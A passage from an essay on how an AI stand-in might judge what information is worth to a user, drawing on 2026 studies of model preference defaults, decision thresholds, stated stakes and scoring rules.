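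Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found similar defaults when models chose hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. Three models' choices implied a value for access to the hotel's club about two to four times that of guests in an earlier study, and a value for a harbour view only 15% to 66% of the guests'. Removing a clause about breakfast and cocktails from the club's description cut the value implied by Llama 3.3's choices from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A seller of information might exploit the same weakness by describing a passage at length.

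Generic utilities are good enough for some purposes. Nearly everyone with a severe allergy would want a warning before getting the vaccine, whatever else they care about, so a well-informed stand-in could rightly mark down an answer that omits it. But knowing more about vaccines wouldn't help the stand-in choose between the technical and plain answers if both were accurate and included the warning.

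### Telling the stand-in what is at stake

One remedy is to tell the stand-in what the user is deciding and how much each outcome matters. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. The stronger GPT and DeepSeek models adjusted closely to a wide range of such ratios. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini barely adjusted when it answered with little or no reasoning.

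Describing the user and letting the model infer the stakes is less reliable. When Reusens and colleagues described a guest on a company-paid business trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as if club access were worth HK$92,562 a night. When they described a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheapest room. In the earlier study of guests, by contrast, business travellers valued the club at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411. A stand-in given only the fact that someone is an immunologist might exaggerate in the same way and choose only technical detail.

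A user's stated priorities can also leave the choice open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four leading models people's rankings of individual items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. When the rankings didn't determine the answer, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even over a bundle of twenty others, and seldom identified this as an assumption. Similarly, if the beginner says that side effects matter more to him than immunology, a stand-in might give up twenty facts about immunology for one about side effects, even though the beginner never said he would make that trade.

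A stand-in could instead point out that it lacks the information to decide. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to do this. In one of their problems, a model has to decide whether to offer a struggling student support. If unnecessary support costs $c_{FP}$ and failing to help a student who then drops out costs $c_{FN}$, it should offer support when the probability of dropping out is at least

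$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

With costs of 100 and 1,000, this threshold is about 0.09. In some problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of similar length. The models learned to name the missing cost and decline to decide, but became worse at complete problems. The researchers therefore sent these to a separately trained model, and this combination had the best overall accuracy for five of the six models they tested.

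An assistant that notices a missing cost can ask the user about it. When there are only two options, it may need only one number, the probability at which the user would switch, because a message changes what the user should do only if it moves the probability across that threshold. Ana could say that she would cancel if the chance of rain were above one in three, and Ben if it were above two in three. The stand-in can then see that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain matters to Ana but not to Ben.

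Thresholds also show who needs the context about the bankrupt company's new customer. A shareholder who would sell at any risk above 30% needs it, because she would sell after reading the claim alone but keep her shares if she knew the rest. Neither the claim nor the context makes a difference to a shareholder who would sell only above 50%. If the user doesn't want to answer questions, the assistant can attach the range to the information: "This matters only if you would sell at a risk between 10% and 40%."

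But a threshold doesn't measure how much a decision matters. Someone with Ana's threshold and a hundred times as much at stake should be willing to pay a hundred times as much for the forecast. The stand-in therefore also needs to know the stakes to decide whether information is worth its price or the time it takes to read.

The assistant's choice of questions can also introduce bias. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how models' preferences about what to find out shape the questions they pursue. In its simulation, the model judges which information is worth having, though the paper acknowledges that other people may be the ones who value it. A model might ask Ana about her guests and her budget but never ask when she would cancel.

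An assistant that asks users nothing has to rely on proxies for their preferences. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) lists prompts, past behaviour and demographic information as examples. Scorers that used such data often predicted individuals' preferences poorly. Instructions about specific factors seem more promising. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models choosing between Amazon sellers weighed the same factors very differently, but targeted instructions shifted their choices towards what users needed.

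### When there is nothing to decide

A user who is only curious has no decision to describe. Stating an accurate belief could count as her decision, as in the bankruptcy example, but someone would still have to choose how to score her accuracy. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), which covers Frankel and Kamenica's result, a measure of uncertainty must be concave and equal zero when the person is certain if it is to match some decision problem. Many measures meet these conditions, and they can rank the same two messages in opposite orders.

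Suppose one message raises a reader's probability that a painting is genuine from 0.5 to 0.7, and another raises her probability that a nearby volcano will erupt this year from 0.001 to 0.05. Under the logarithmic rule, the message about the painting is worth 0.08 and the one about the volcano 0.15. A quadratic rule, which penalises the squared error of her stated probability, values a message at the square of the change in that probability, so the message about the painting is worth 0.04 and the one about the volcano 0.002. Her wish to understand the world better doesn't determine which rule is right or whether she cares about paintings.

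When someone reads out of curiosity, it is probably better to let them choose what to read. A stand-in could read fifty articles, check them for misleading omissions, and describe each in a sentence. The descriptions would reveal some of the contents, but this matters little if the articles are free.

A stand-in that forgets is also useful for information that a person may not want. A patient could have it read her test results and pass on only what she can act on. She would have to set this rule before it read them. If it asked whether she wanted to hear her prognosis, and did so only when the news was bad, she would learn from the question that the news was bad.
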